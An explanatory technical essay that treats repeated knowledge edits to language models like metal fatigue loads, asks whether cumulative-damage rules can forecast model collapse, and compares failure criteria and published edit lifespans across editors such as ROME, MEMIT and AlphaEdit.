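# Forecasting when repeated model edits will make a language model fail

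## Model edits, metal fatigue and the forecasting question

Model editing changes a trained language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact and otherwise behaves as before. Developers want it because facts go out of date and retraining is expensive. A related practice, machine unlearning, aims to remove the influence of chosen training data. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) trace much of the demand for it to privacy law, particularly the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people require companies to erase their personal data. With both practices, whoever maintains the model has to keep changing the same weights, and eventually needs to know how many more changes the model can take before it fails.

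A model can fail after a small number of edits, and the usual checks may give no warning. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) describes runs of 1,000 edits on five pairings of an open model with an editing method. Three of the five ended at the level of guessing on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge. Edit success, the share of edited facts that the model states as intended, stayed at 1.00 throughout. The editing method alone did not determine the outcome, since MEMIT left one model with an MMLU score of 0.605 and reduced another's to 0.2425.

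Engineers face a similar question about axles, wings and bridges, which easily survive any single load but break after very many. They answer it with cumulative-damage models, which estimate how much of a part's life its past loads have used up. This approach might also forecast when an edited language model will fail, but only if edits damage the model in something like the way loads damage a part.

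### What one edit does

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each containing a feed-forward block, which is a small network with two weight matrices. Researchers who edit facts treat the second matrix, W, as a key-value store. The key is a vector k that represents a subject. Multiplying it by W gives the value, a vector v = Wk that encodes what the model retrieves about that subject.

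Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, give the example of moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. To get the key, they put short random texts in front of the words "Space Needle", ran them through the model, and averaged the activity that reached W at the last piece of the name. To get the new value, they searched by gradient descent for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the block's output, with a penalty for disturbing what the model says about the Space Needle in general. The remaining step is to make W return the new value for the old key. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, write the solution as

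$$W' = W + \frac{(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

W is the matrix before the edit and W' the matrix after it. The vector v_old is W's current output, Wk, and v_new is the value that produces the new answer. C is the average of the matrix kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text (Meng, Bau and colleagues used Wikipedia), so it shows the directions in which ordinary keys are most concentrated. C⁻¹ is its inverse. The sign ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row, and the denominator is a number that sets the scale. A column times a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one row. Such a matrix has rank one, which is why the edit is called a "rank-one update".

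Multiplying W' by k gives exactly v_new. Of all the matrices with that property, this one disturbs the outputs for ordinary keys least, on average and in squared distance. Least is not zero, though. For some other key q, belonging to a subject nobody meant to touch, the output moves by

$$(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}q}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

and this vanishes only if the two keys have no overlap once C⁻¹ has reweighted them. Suppose the fraction is one tenth. A single edit then shifts the output for q by a tenth of the change it makes for k, which may alter nothing that a test can detect. A thousand such edits could shift it by a hundred times the size of one edit's change if all the shifts point the same way, but by only about three times if they point in unrelated directions, because random steps partly cancel. The count of edits alone does not settle which of these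 happens.

ROME, the method of Meng, Bau and colleagues, applies the formula to one middle layer, one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which solves a related least-squares problem for many facts together and spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the open model GPT-J. In unlearning by gradient ascent, the developer adjusts the weights step by step to raise the ordinary training loss on the data to be forgotten, with no target value to write.

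### Single, batch and sequential editing

In single editing, a researcher makes one change to a fresh model and tests the result. Batch editing solves for many facts jointly, starting from the original weights. In sequential editing, each edit starts from the weights the last one left, so even v_old comes from a matrix that earlier edits have altered. A maintainer with a stream of corrections has to edit sequentially.

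It matters a lot whether edits are made all at once or one at a time. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues put 10,000 facts into GPT-J, 96.7% of the edits succeeded with MEMIT, which makes them in bulk, and 21.0% with ROME, which makes them one at a time. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0% before any editing, 26.6% after MEMIT and 0.9% after ROME. MEMIT and ROME also differ in method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing in bulk. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Batch editing still worked after 10,000 edits, but MEMIT and the later editor AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, with steep falls in edit success and in accuracy on a sentiment test unrelated to the edits.

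They also derived a sequential update that reproduces the batch solution at every step, apart from rounding errors. If a long series of separate writes can end at the same weights as one joint solution, then editing facts one at a time does not in itself ruin a model. The harm has to come from what the usual editors write at each step, so a forecast based only on the number of facts edited will go wrong.

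### How metal fatigue works

The axle of a railway wagon bends slightly under the weight above it, which stretches one side and squeezes the other. The two sides swap every half turn, and each full turn is one load cycle. The stress is far below what would break the axle in a single pull, and the axle may run for years before it snaps. *Data-driven method for real-time prediction and uncertainty quantification of fatigue failure* (2021) defines fatigue failure along these lines, as the breakdown of a component whose material weakens under oscillating loads below its ultimate tensile strength, the stress at which it would break outright.

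Metal fatigue damages a part through cracks, which start where stress concentrates, at a hole, a sharp corner or a flaw inside the metal. At first a crack grows by a minute amount per cycle, but as it gets longer, the stress at its tip rises and it grows faster. Once that stress exceeds what the material can resist, the rest of the section breaks almost at once. Fatigue failures look sudden because there is little to see from outside for most of the part's life, even though the damage builds up over millions of cycles.

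Engineers predict fatigue failures by testing small samples of the metal. A machine repeatedly loads each sample at a constant amplitude and counts the cycles until it breaks. The S-N curve plots the stress, S, against the number of cycles survived, N. Life usually falls steeply as stress rises. If life varies with the inverse fifth power of the stress, halving the stress multiplies the life by 32. Some steels seem to have a stress below which they never fail, although metallurgists dispute whether any metal has such a limit. Apparently identical samples also differ a good deal in how long they last, so *Probabilistic formulation of Miner's rule and application to structural fatigue* (2023) treats the number of cycles to failure as random and computes a probability of survival instead of a date of fracture.

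Loads in service are rarely constant, so engineers need a way to combine the damage they cause. The best-known method is the linear damage rule, which adds up the fraction of life that each kind of load has used. In *Cumulative fatigue damage and life prediction theories*, Fatemi and Yang (1998) reviewed the damage models for metals and sorted them into six families, only one of which consisted of linear rules.

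### A correspondence to test

Applying these methods to language models requires matching concepts from metal fatigue to concepts in model editing. The table shows the obvious way to match them, which is a hypothesis. Any row may be false even if the others hold.

| Metal part | Edited model | What the match assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Load cycle | Edit | Edits of one kind each use up a predictable share of the model's life |
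| Load amplitude | Edit difficulty | A forecaster can measure difficulty before making the edit |
| Crack length | Damage variable, such as growth of the edited weights | One number tracks the accumulated harm, and it does not fall back |
| Fracture | Collapse: a test score at or below a threshold fixed in advance | Failure has a definite point |

There is already evidence against the analogy between edits and load cycles, at least for some editors. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied methods that rescale the signals behind each update using running statistics from all the edits so far. They applied the same later edits to two copies of a model, one that had gone through the earlier half of the sequence and one that had skipped it. The later edits worked better on the first copy. This doesn't necessarily defeat the analogy, since a single overload can slow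 a crack in metal for some time afterwards, and the comparison measured how well the later edits took, not general capability. Still, an estimate of how many edits a model can take with one editor is a poor guide to how many it can take with another.

Edit difficulty is an awkward stand-in for load amplitude. In a fatigue test, the operator sets the load, and a cycle of 200 megapascals is the same at the start as at the end. A natural measure of an edit's load would be the size of the change to W, which in the simplest case (C equal to the identity matrix) is the length of v_new − v_old divided by the length of k. That size depends on the state of the model. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that as edits enlarge the matrix, the editor's search returns larger target values, and writing those enlarges the matrix further. The same fact can therefore be a light load early in a sequence and a heavy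 one later. The stress at a crack's tip may be a better comparison, because it rises as the crack lengthens even though the outside load stays fixed.

Fatigue damage in metal does not heal when the part rests, and engineers would not expect a crack to shrink under further loading. A language model's edit success, however, can recover as edits continue. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) extended an earlier test of AlphaEdit from 3,000 sequential edits to 10,000. Edit success stayed high on all four models through 2,000 edits. On GPT-J, it had dropped at 5,000 edits but later rebounded almost fully. Edit success is not the same as general capability. Either it was a poor gauge of the underlying damage or the damage reversed. A forecaster who stops counting at the first bad score would record a failure in either case.

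Models are easier to test repeatedly than metal because they can be copied exactly. An engineer can break a metal sample only once, and no two samples are quite alike, but a laboratory can save a model's weights after 500 edits and try a dozen different continuations from that point. The remaining variation in results comes mainly from which facts the editor wrote and in what order, and an experimenter controls both.

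### Curved decline and additive life are separate matters

In a common picture of editing, capability declines slowly and then collapses. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes both stages and reports that ROME kept writing new facts with complete success until the catastrophic stage. A rule that adds up fractions of life need not fail just because adding is linear and the decline is not.

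Suppose that the loss of capability is x³ for every kind of edit, where x is the fraction of the model's life used and failure comes at a loss of 1. The decline is sharply curved, so halfway through its life the model shows only an eighth of the loss that counts as failure. Suppose also that the effect of further edits depends only on their kind and the loss so far. If a model lasts for 1,000 easy edits or 200 hard ones, then after 500 easy edits x is 0.5 and the model can take another 100 hard edits, which is half of 200, so the two fractions sum to exactly 1.

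If loss instead rises linearly with easy edits but still rises with the cube of hard ones, the 500 easy edits bring the model to half of the failing loss. On the hard-edit curve that point lies at x ≈ 0.79, so the model can take about 41 more hard edits instead of the forecast 100, and the fractions sum to roughly 0.71 at failure. The mismatch between the two curves makes the forecast too high by more than half of the 100 edits it predicted.

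So when all the edits are of one kind, a plot of capability against the number of edits shows the shape of the decline but cannot confirm or refute additivity, however steep the decline is. Testing whether the fractions add up requires measuring the collapse point for each of two kinds of edit applied alone, then doing a run that mixes them.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test or fitted any fatigue damage rule to data on editing or unlearning. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) measures a "fatigue capacity" for a language model, but the term refers to how well the model follows many instructions within one answer, and the model's weights never change. The closest thing to an additive law for edits is in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which writes the total shift in a model's internal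 representations as the sum of the shifts from each edit. That sum holds arithmetically for any sequence of changes, so it would support a forecast only if each edit's contribution stayed about the same size regardless of earlier edits. The paper's analysis assumes that the main directions of the representation space are stable only within a short stretch of editing, and it presents even that as an idealization. In its measurements, the dominant directions hold up reasonably well early in a sequence, while the weak ones deteriorate fast.

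Studies of how edited weights grow come closer to a damage curve, although their results differ on its shape. Liu, Liu and colleagues derive upper bounds that rise linearly or logarithmically with the number of edits, depending on the editor, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues fit an exponential to measured weights under sequential MEMIT. The bounds hold only if the gap between old and new values never exceeds a fixed size, which is hard to reconcile with target values that grow along with the matrix. Liu, Zhu and colleagues also record a collapse point for long editing runs, and they ran two collections of facts separately, so a rough equivalent of fatigue life already exists for one kind of edit, but a run that mixes kinds seems to be missing.

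## Choosing the failure threshold and the tests that detect it

An edited model keeps producing text however badly the edits have damaged it, so the forecaster has to choose a threshold for failure, and the number of edits the model survives depends on that choice. Atul Anand's *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* reports three runs in which AlphaEdit made the same 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B in different orders. This open model scored 0.6275 on MMLU before editing and 0.2750, 0.2450 and 0.5175 after the three runs. Guessing scores 0.25, so the first two edited models had failed by any reasonable threshold. The third failed if the threshold is 0.55 but not if it is 0.50.

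The forecaster must fix both the test and the threshold before the first edit, because someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the test scores can make almost any forecast come out right. Additive rules also need a common test, because they add the fractions of life used by different kinds of edit. If one team measures the life for easy edits with a sentiment test and another measures the life for hard edits with a maths test, the two fractions refer to different failures and their sum is meaningless.

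It also helps to know what a completely ruined model would score on each candidate test, since a threshold below that score will never detect a failure. These scores differ a lot between tests.

| Test | What counts as a good result | Score of a ruined model |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success or locality on CounterFact, a set of invented facts | The right one of two answers is the more probable | About 50% |
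| Edit success or locality on ZsRE, a set of factual questions | The right answer is the model's top choice | About 0% |
| Perplexity | Ordinary text does not surprise the model | No fixed value |
| GLUE-style language tasks | The model picks the right label | Depends on the label it falls back on |
| MMLU | The model picks the right option out of four | About 25% |
| GSM8K, a set of maths word problems | The final number is correct | About 0% |

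### Edit success and locality

Researchers report edit success more often than any other measure, but it is a bad failure criterion. Anand found three pairings of editing method and model that scored at guessing level on MMLU while edit success was still 1.00: AlphaEdit on Qwen (0.2750), MEMIT on Mistral-7B (0.2425) and an aggressive version of LoRA on Mistral (0.2125). All three used published settings. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to the model's own. Locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay the same, also looked unremarkable.

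Part of the trouble is that many evaluations score leniently. They use "teacher forcing", feeding the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while testing the later ones, so one mistake cannot lead to another. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), every editing method did worse when models had to write their own answers, and the weaker methods dropped the most. Ren, Song and colleagues also scored answers the model wrote itself, and AlphaEdit's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was only about 69%. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new answer and never mention the old one.

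Stricter scoring measures the edits more accurately, but it doesn't measure the condition of the rest of the model. Edits can succeed even though the model is damaged, or fail while it stays healthy. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used MEMIT to make 107 especially difficult edits to GPT-2-XL, a small older model. Only 23 succeeded, yet the model was barely worse at predicting ordinary text. An editor that changes almost nothing does almost no harm, so low edit success may mean that the editor is ineffective and the model is healthy.

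Locality usually samples a few simple completions, so it can misjudge whether an edit has damaged the model. Yang, Sun and colleagues give two examples from GPT-2-XL. After an edit that changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, locality was a perfect 1, but the model's score had dropped to 0.5462 on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense where guessing scores 0.5. After an edit that moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, locality was 0, but the model scored 0.7078 on PIQA, almost exactly its original score.

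### CP@60 and the score of a ruined model

Liu, Zhu and colleagues define a collapse point called CP@60, the first checkpoint at which the model's CounterFact score is 60 or lower. The score combines three percentages: efficacy E (edit success), generalization G (success on paraphrased questions) and specificity S (locality on questions about related subjects). It is their harmonic mean,

$$\text{Score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{G} + \frac{1}{S}}$$

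which a single low value pulls down further than it would an ordinary average. The criterion is still fairly tolerant. If E and G are both 100, S can fall to 33.3 before the score reaches 60, so an editor could corrupt two thirds of the answers about related subjects without triggering it.

A threshold of 60 makes sense for CounterFact because a ruined model can still score about 50. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, however improbable both are, and a model that writes gibberish will rank the new answer first about half the time. ZsRE is much stricter, because the intended answer has to be more probable than anything else the model could write. Llama-3 was ruined after around 20,000 edits with MEMIT, but its efficacy was still 50.95 on CounterFact, compared with 0.95 on ZsRE. Someone who saw only the CounterFact figure might think that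 half of the edits had survived, and a threshold of 40 would probably never have recorded a collapse.

In the same results, MEMIT's efficacy of 50.95 and specificity of 49.05 add up to exactly 100, which is another sign of ruin. For two other failed editors on Llama-3, PRUNE and RECT, the sums are within 0.01 of 100. These sums are expected if the model's choice between the old and new answers no longer depends on the subject of the question. Whenever such a model ranks the new answer higher, it passes the question about the edited subject and fails the ones about related subjects, and the reverse holds when it ranks the old answer higher.

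CP@60 is a reasonable way to detect that editing has stopped working, but it does not measure general capability. The unedited Llama-3 has an efficacy of 7.18, a generalization of 9.39 and a specificity of 89.79, which gives a score of about 12. Taken literally, the definition counts this healthy model as collapsed because it has not yet been taught the invented facts. Liu, Zhu and colleagues therefore tracked capability separately, with MMLU and five tasks from GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tests.

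### Perplexity as a cheap substitute

Running a set of benchmarks after every edit takes far too long, and this led Yang, Sun and colleagues to propose perplexity as a substitute in 2024. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The calculation needs no answer key and works on a handful of sentences.

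Yang, Sun and colleagues checked whether perplexity tracks task performance by editing GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B into 23 versions each, with perplexities from the original value up to about 50,000. They tested every version on PIQA, HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). The rank correlations between perplexity and performance were 0.85 to 1.00 in size, where 1 means that perplexity and the test put the versions in exactly the same order. On three harder tests, run only on Llama-2, the correlations were 0.59 to 0.90. They then counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity exceeded 1,000. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) reused their set of 50 test sentences to check for collapse.

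The weaker correlations on two question-answering tests should have been a warning that perplexity was slow to reflect the damage. Yang, Sun and colleagues attribute them to scores that had already fallen to the guessing level while perplexity was still rising. In one of their own runs, 107 ordinary MEMIT edits raised Llama-2's perplexity from 37 to about 100, a tenth of the threshold. By then, accuracy had fallen from 0.1859 to 0.0116 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 0.3691 to 0.2834 on a subset of MMLU. However, Yang, Sun and colleagues recommended perplexity for spotting drastic changes, not for fine comparisons.

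Anand's results are harder to reconcile with any perplexity threshold, because a threshold low enough to flag a failed model would also flag a working one. In one control run, MEMIT gave each fact another fact's answer, and Qwen ended with a perplexity of 14.65 and an MMLU score of 0.2825. After aggressive LoRA instead, Qwen had a perplexity of 39.23 but an MMLU score of 0.6100.

Perplexity can miss serious damage because it averages over all tokens. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of compressed models, points out that common tokens dominate the average. Suppose that only one token in a hundred requires arithmetic, and that the model's probability for the right token falls tenfold on those tokens. The average log loss rises by 0.023, which raises a perplexity of 10 to about 10.2, although the model can no longer do arithmetic. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language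 Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused roughly this kind of damage by deleting the strongest 1% of directions from weight matrices in selected layers of Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K accuracy fell by 32.4 points while perplexity rose by 0.22. They were not editing facts, but their result shows how much reasoning a model can lose with hardly any change in perplexity.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models trained from scratch on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they have the same perplexity, even if they differ in size and design. There is little reason to expect this to hold after editing, which produces models that ordinary training would not. For edited models, perplexity is useful only as a warning sign between full tests. A sharp rise is a good reason to run the benchmarks early, but stable perplexity does not justify skipping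 them.

### GLUE, MMLU and reasoning tests

Direct tests of capability avoid most of these problems, though some make better failure criteria than others. GLUE-style tasks are quick, but researchers often score them with F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. If a ruined model gives the same answer every time, its F1 depends on which answer it repeats. For example, one GLUE task asks whether a sentence is grammatical. If 70% of the sentences are, a model that always says "yes" gets an F1 of 0.82, while one that always says "no" gets 0.

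MMLU covers many subjects and has a clear guessing level, but its scores are imprecise when researchers use only part of it. Anand's scores are all multiples of 1/400, so the test apparently had 400 questions. At that size, a model whose true accuracy is 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.024, so its measured score will often be off by two or three points. In Anand's runs, random noise too small to do real damage left Qwen's score anywhere from 0.6125 to 0.6325. If researchers set the threshold only a few points below the starting score, they would record failures that never happened.

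Reasoning tests require the model to get a series of steps right and produce the answer itself, so damage tends to show clearly. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which edits medical facts, sequential editing with MEMIT reduced one model's GSM8K accuracy from 77.9% to 0. These tests can also reveal damage from an editor that looks safe. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) made 1,000 sequential edits to Llama-3 with AlphaEdit. The edits had a 99.79% success rate, but the edited model did noticeably worse on HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

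Averaging capability tests with edit success would be a mistake because the average can hide a loss of general ability. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* reports a total that gives equal weight to efficacy, generalization, specificity and general ability. An editor that scored 100 on the first three and reduced general ability to 0 would still get 75. For a forecast, it is safer to set a threshold for each capability test and count the model as failed when it crosses any of them.

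### Damage that leaves accuracy unchanged

Even a full set of accuracy tests can miss harm that matters in use. Anand's main finding concerns models that receive documents along with a question, as they do when a search system supplies them. The model then has to decide whether to believe the document or its own memory. Anand measured this on facts that nobody had edited, using

$$M = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q, c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q, c)$$

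Here q is the question, c the document, y_mem the answer the model gives from memory and y_alt a competing answer. M is positive when the model favours the competing answer, and the further M is from zero, the more confident the model is.

A cautious version of LoRA left Qwen's MMLU score at exactly 0.6275 after 1,000 edits, but the spread of M across questions shrank by 36%, so the model distinguished less sharply between cases. Shrinkage alone would be harmless if the most confident decisions were still the most reliable. To check, Anand ranked the decisions by confidence and computed the error rate among the most confident ones, at every cut-off from a few decisions to all of them. The area under the resulting curve rose by 0.107, so confidence had become a worse guide to whether the model was right. With MEMIT, the area rose by 0.102 and MMLU was 0.6050.

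Any change to the weights of that size might do the same, so Anand added random noise to the same layers of an unedited model, matching the size of the real update in each layer. The area rose by only 0.005. In further runs with stronger noise, the most severe level cut MMLU to 0.3725 but raised the area by 0.088, still less than MEMIT did. This is fairly strong evidence that the harm came from what the edits wrote into the weights rather than the size of the change. It is also evidence against using the weight norm as the only damage variable, at least while updates are moderate. On Mistral, aggressive LoRA made such large changes that noise of the same size also destroyed the model.

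The effect probably matters in practice, although its size is uncertain. When Anand gave the models retrieved documents, accuracy fell from 0.592 to 0.471 after cautious LoRA and to 0.454 after MEMIT, but every question came with a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading document, which is harsher than normal use. On Mistral, the rise in the area varied from 0.047 to 0.149 depending only on the order of the edits. Over the 1,000 edits of the cautious LoRA run, perplexity rose from 9.80 to 28.96 but MMLU did not change, so a forecast based on MMLU alone would have shown the model no closer to failure.

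### Checkpoints only bracket the failure

Laboratories test edited models at intervals, so a recorded collapse point is the upper end of a range. If a model passes at 300 edits and fails at 400, it crossed the threshold somewhere after edit 300 and no later than edit 400. Liu, Zhu and colleagues attach the same qualification to CP@60. Recording 400 overstates how many edits the model withstood, unless it happened to fail on the 400th.

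The error carries over into every later calculation. If this model failed somewhere between 300 and 400 edits, a second copy has used between 0.50 and 0.67 of its life after 200 edits of the same kind. A forecaster who recorded 400 will always choose the most optimistic figure, in this case 0.50. The range can be much wider when checkpoints are far apart. Ren, Song and colleagues tested the mathematical reasoning of a small reasoning model after 10 and after 100 edits with ROME. Average accuracy had dropped by 2.74 points after 10 edits and was close to zero after 100. The model's life therefore lies somewhere between 10 and 100 edits, which is too wide a range to use in a damage sum.

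The laboratory can narrow the range with little extra work by returning to the weights it saved at 300 edits and reapplying the later edits from there. It can test at 350, then at 325 or 375, and so on, and find the failing edit among the hundred candidates in at most seven tests. This method assumes that the score crosses the threshold once and stays below it. Noise near the threshold can break that assumption, and so can a real recovery like those researchers have seen in GPT-J's edit success. Repeating the failed test on new questions guards against noise, but only more closely spaced checkpoints reveal a dip that has already reversed.

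### A specification for a forecast

For a model of about Qwen's size, the following tests and thresholds would be enough to estimate how many edits of each kind it can take before failing. The numbers are judgement calls, but the forecaster should write them down before starting.

- Tasks: at least 1,000 MMLU questions, which brings the standard error down to about 0.015, and GSM8K with free answers. A model that will work with retrieved documents also needs a test of how it weighs evidence. Edit success belongs in a separate column.
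- Threshold: the model fails when it has lost half of its lead over guessing on any task, and a repeat on new questions confirms it. For a model that starts at 0.6275 on MMLU, that means a score of about 0.44.
- Checkpoint spacing: no more than a tenth of the expected life, with perplexity measured in between and the weights saved each time. After a failure, the forecaster goes back to the last passing checkpoint and narrows the range.
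- Seeds: at least five random orders of the same edits, with a separate life reported for each. MEMIT and AlphaEdit involve no randomness of their own, so repeating a run in the same order just reproduces the same result. Anand ran three orders and judged that too few to pin down the size of the effect on Mistral.
- Noise control: at each checkpoint, a copy of the unedited model with random changes of the same size in the same layers, put through the same tests. If that copy fails at about the same point, the size of the weight change may be an adequate damage variable. If it stays healthy while the edited model fails, the forecaster needs a different one.

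## Comparing how many edits models have survived in experiments

### Gradual, then catastrophic forgetting

The usual account of how repeated editing degrades a model comes from *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2024 paper by Akshat Gupta, Anurag Rao and Gopala Anumanchipalli. They edited two older open models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), one fact at a time. To test the editing method ROME, they used four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and never edited the same subject twice. At first the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at four GLUE tasks. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, it abruptly forgot the earlier edits and could no longer do the GLUE tasks or accept new edits.

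MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. With MEMIT, GPT-J entered the catastrophic stage after about 1,400 edits and forgot only about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME. Capability tests did not always show the gradual stage. GPT-J kept its GLUE scores as MEMIT edits accumulated, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before its abrupt collapse. With both editors, the distance between the edited and original weights grew steadily, then jumped at about the point of collapse.

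The range for ROME is a poor measure of cumulative damage from edits. Gupta and colleagues traced ROME's collapses to single edits that also ruined a fresh model, so the number of edits survived depended largely on when such an edit came up. MEMIT's collapses had a different cause, since the edit that triggered collapse in an already edited model did no such harm when it was applied first.

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested newer models on a wider range of abilities and concluded that most editing methods are safe for only a few dozen edits. In one example, they asked Llama-2-7B for the total downloads of a program that had 60 in its first month, three times as many in its second, and 30% fewer than that in its third. The unedited model correctly answered 366. After 50 MEMIT edits it answered 306, and after 100 it answered 126, both times in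 fluent sentences. By 500 edits it scored 0 on all four main benchmarks. Ruined models could score below the guessing level on MMLU because they had to write out their answers, and they wrote nothing or random characters.

Editing lowered some benchmark scores faster than others. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B still had 97% of its original MMLU score but only 68% of its original score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark. This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Li and colleagues that editing harms all abilities to roughly the same extent. It also means that a forecaster who includes maths will find that the model survived fewer edits in the same run.

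### Published lives side by side

Two papers from 2026 follow editing runs much further. Liu, Zhu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B and GPT-J one fact at a time and recorded collapse points using their CP@60 criterion, which measures editing quality. They ran MEMIT and three editors designed to do less damage. PRUNE, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, shrinks the strongest components of the accumulated weight change. RECT changes only the weights most relevant to each edit, and AlphaEdit steers its updates away from directions that existing knowledge uses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, edited Llama-3-8B in batches of 100.

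Each range in the table runs from the last checkpoint at which the model was known to be sound to the first at which it had failed. "More than" means that the run ended without failure.

| Source | Editor | Model | Dataset | Facts per step | Sign of failure | Life in edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | ROME | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | CounterFact | 1 | Abrupt loss of edits and GLUE tasks | 100 to 1,000, by sample |
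| Gupta and colleagues | MEMIT | GPT-J | CounterFact | 1 | Abrupt loss of earlier edits | About 1,400 |
| Li and colleagues | ROME | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | CounterFact | 1 | MMLU near 0 | 50–100 |
| Li and colleagues | MEMIT | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B | CounterFact | 1 | MMLU near 0 | 100–500 |
| Li and colleagues | PMET, a relative of MEMIT | Llama-2-7B | CounterFact | 1 | MMLU near 0 | More than 1,000 |
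| Li and colleagues | PMET | Mistral-7B | CounterFact | 1 | MMLU near 0 | 10–20 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | MEMIT, PRUNE, RECT | Llama-3-8B | CounterFact | 1 | CP@60 | 400 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | CounterFact | 1 | CP@60 | 4,000 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | MEMIT, PRUNE | GPT-J | CounterFact | 1 | CP@60 | 1,600 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | RECT | GPT-J | CounterFact | 1 | CP@60 | 2,800 |
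| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | AlphaEdit | GPT-J | CounterFact | 1 | CP@60 | 17,000 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B | CounterFact | 1 | CP@60 | More than 20,877 |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | MEMIT, PRUNE, RECT | Llama-3-8B | WikiBio | 1 | Edit success of 0 | 306 or fewer |
| Zhang and colleagues | MEMIT | Llama-3-8B | CounterFact | 100 | Loss of edit success and GLUE tasks | 1,000–2,000 |
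| Zhang and colleagues | AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | CounterFact | 100 | Loss of GLUE tasks | About 8,000 |
| Anand | AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CounterFact | Probably 100 | MMLU near guessing | 100–1,000 in two orders out of three |
| Anand | MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CounterFact | 100 | MMLU near guessing | More than 1,000 |

These lives range from under 20 edits to over 20,000, and both the editor and the model make a large difference. The CP@60 results show some regularity. MEMIT lasted four times as long on GPT-J as on Llama-3, and multiplying AlphaEdit's life on Llama-3 by the same factor predicts 16,000 edits on GPT-J, close to the recorded 17,000. For RECT, however, this method predicts 1,600 edits, while the experiment recorded 2,800. Part of that error may come from the checkpoints, since the three editors that all failed by 400 edits on Llama-3 may have failed at different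 points.

Results for the same editor and model also vary between laboratories. Llama-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit lasted about 2,000 edits in the experiments of Liu, Liu and colleagues, 4,000 by CP@60, and about 8,000 in batches of 100 with GLUE as the criterion. A forecaster who takes one of these figures from the literature could therefore start with a number that is wrong by a factor of four.

Results also differ for PRUNE. Ma and colleagues report that it preserves much of a model's general ability, but in tests by Liu, Zhu and colleagues it reached its collapse point at the same checkpoint as plain MEMIT on both Llama-3 and GPT-J. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because CP@60 measures editing quality rather than general ability, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues ran the version of PRUNE in AlphaEdit's code, while using the official code for the other editors. It does suggest that any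 benefit PRUNE has for general ability doesn't increase the number of successful edits a model can take.

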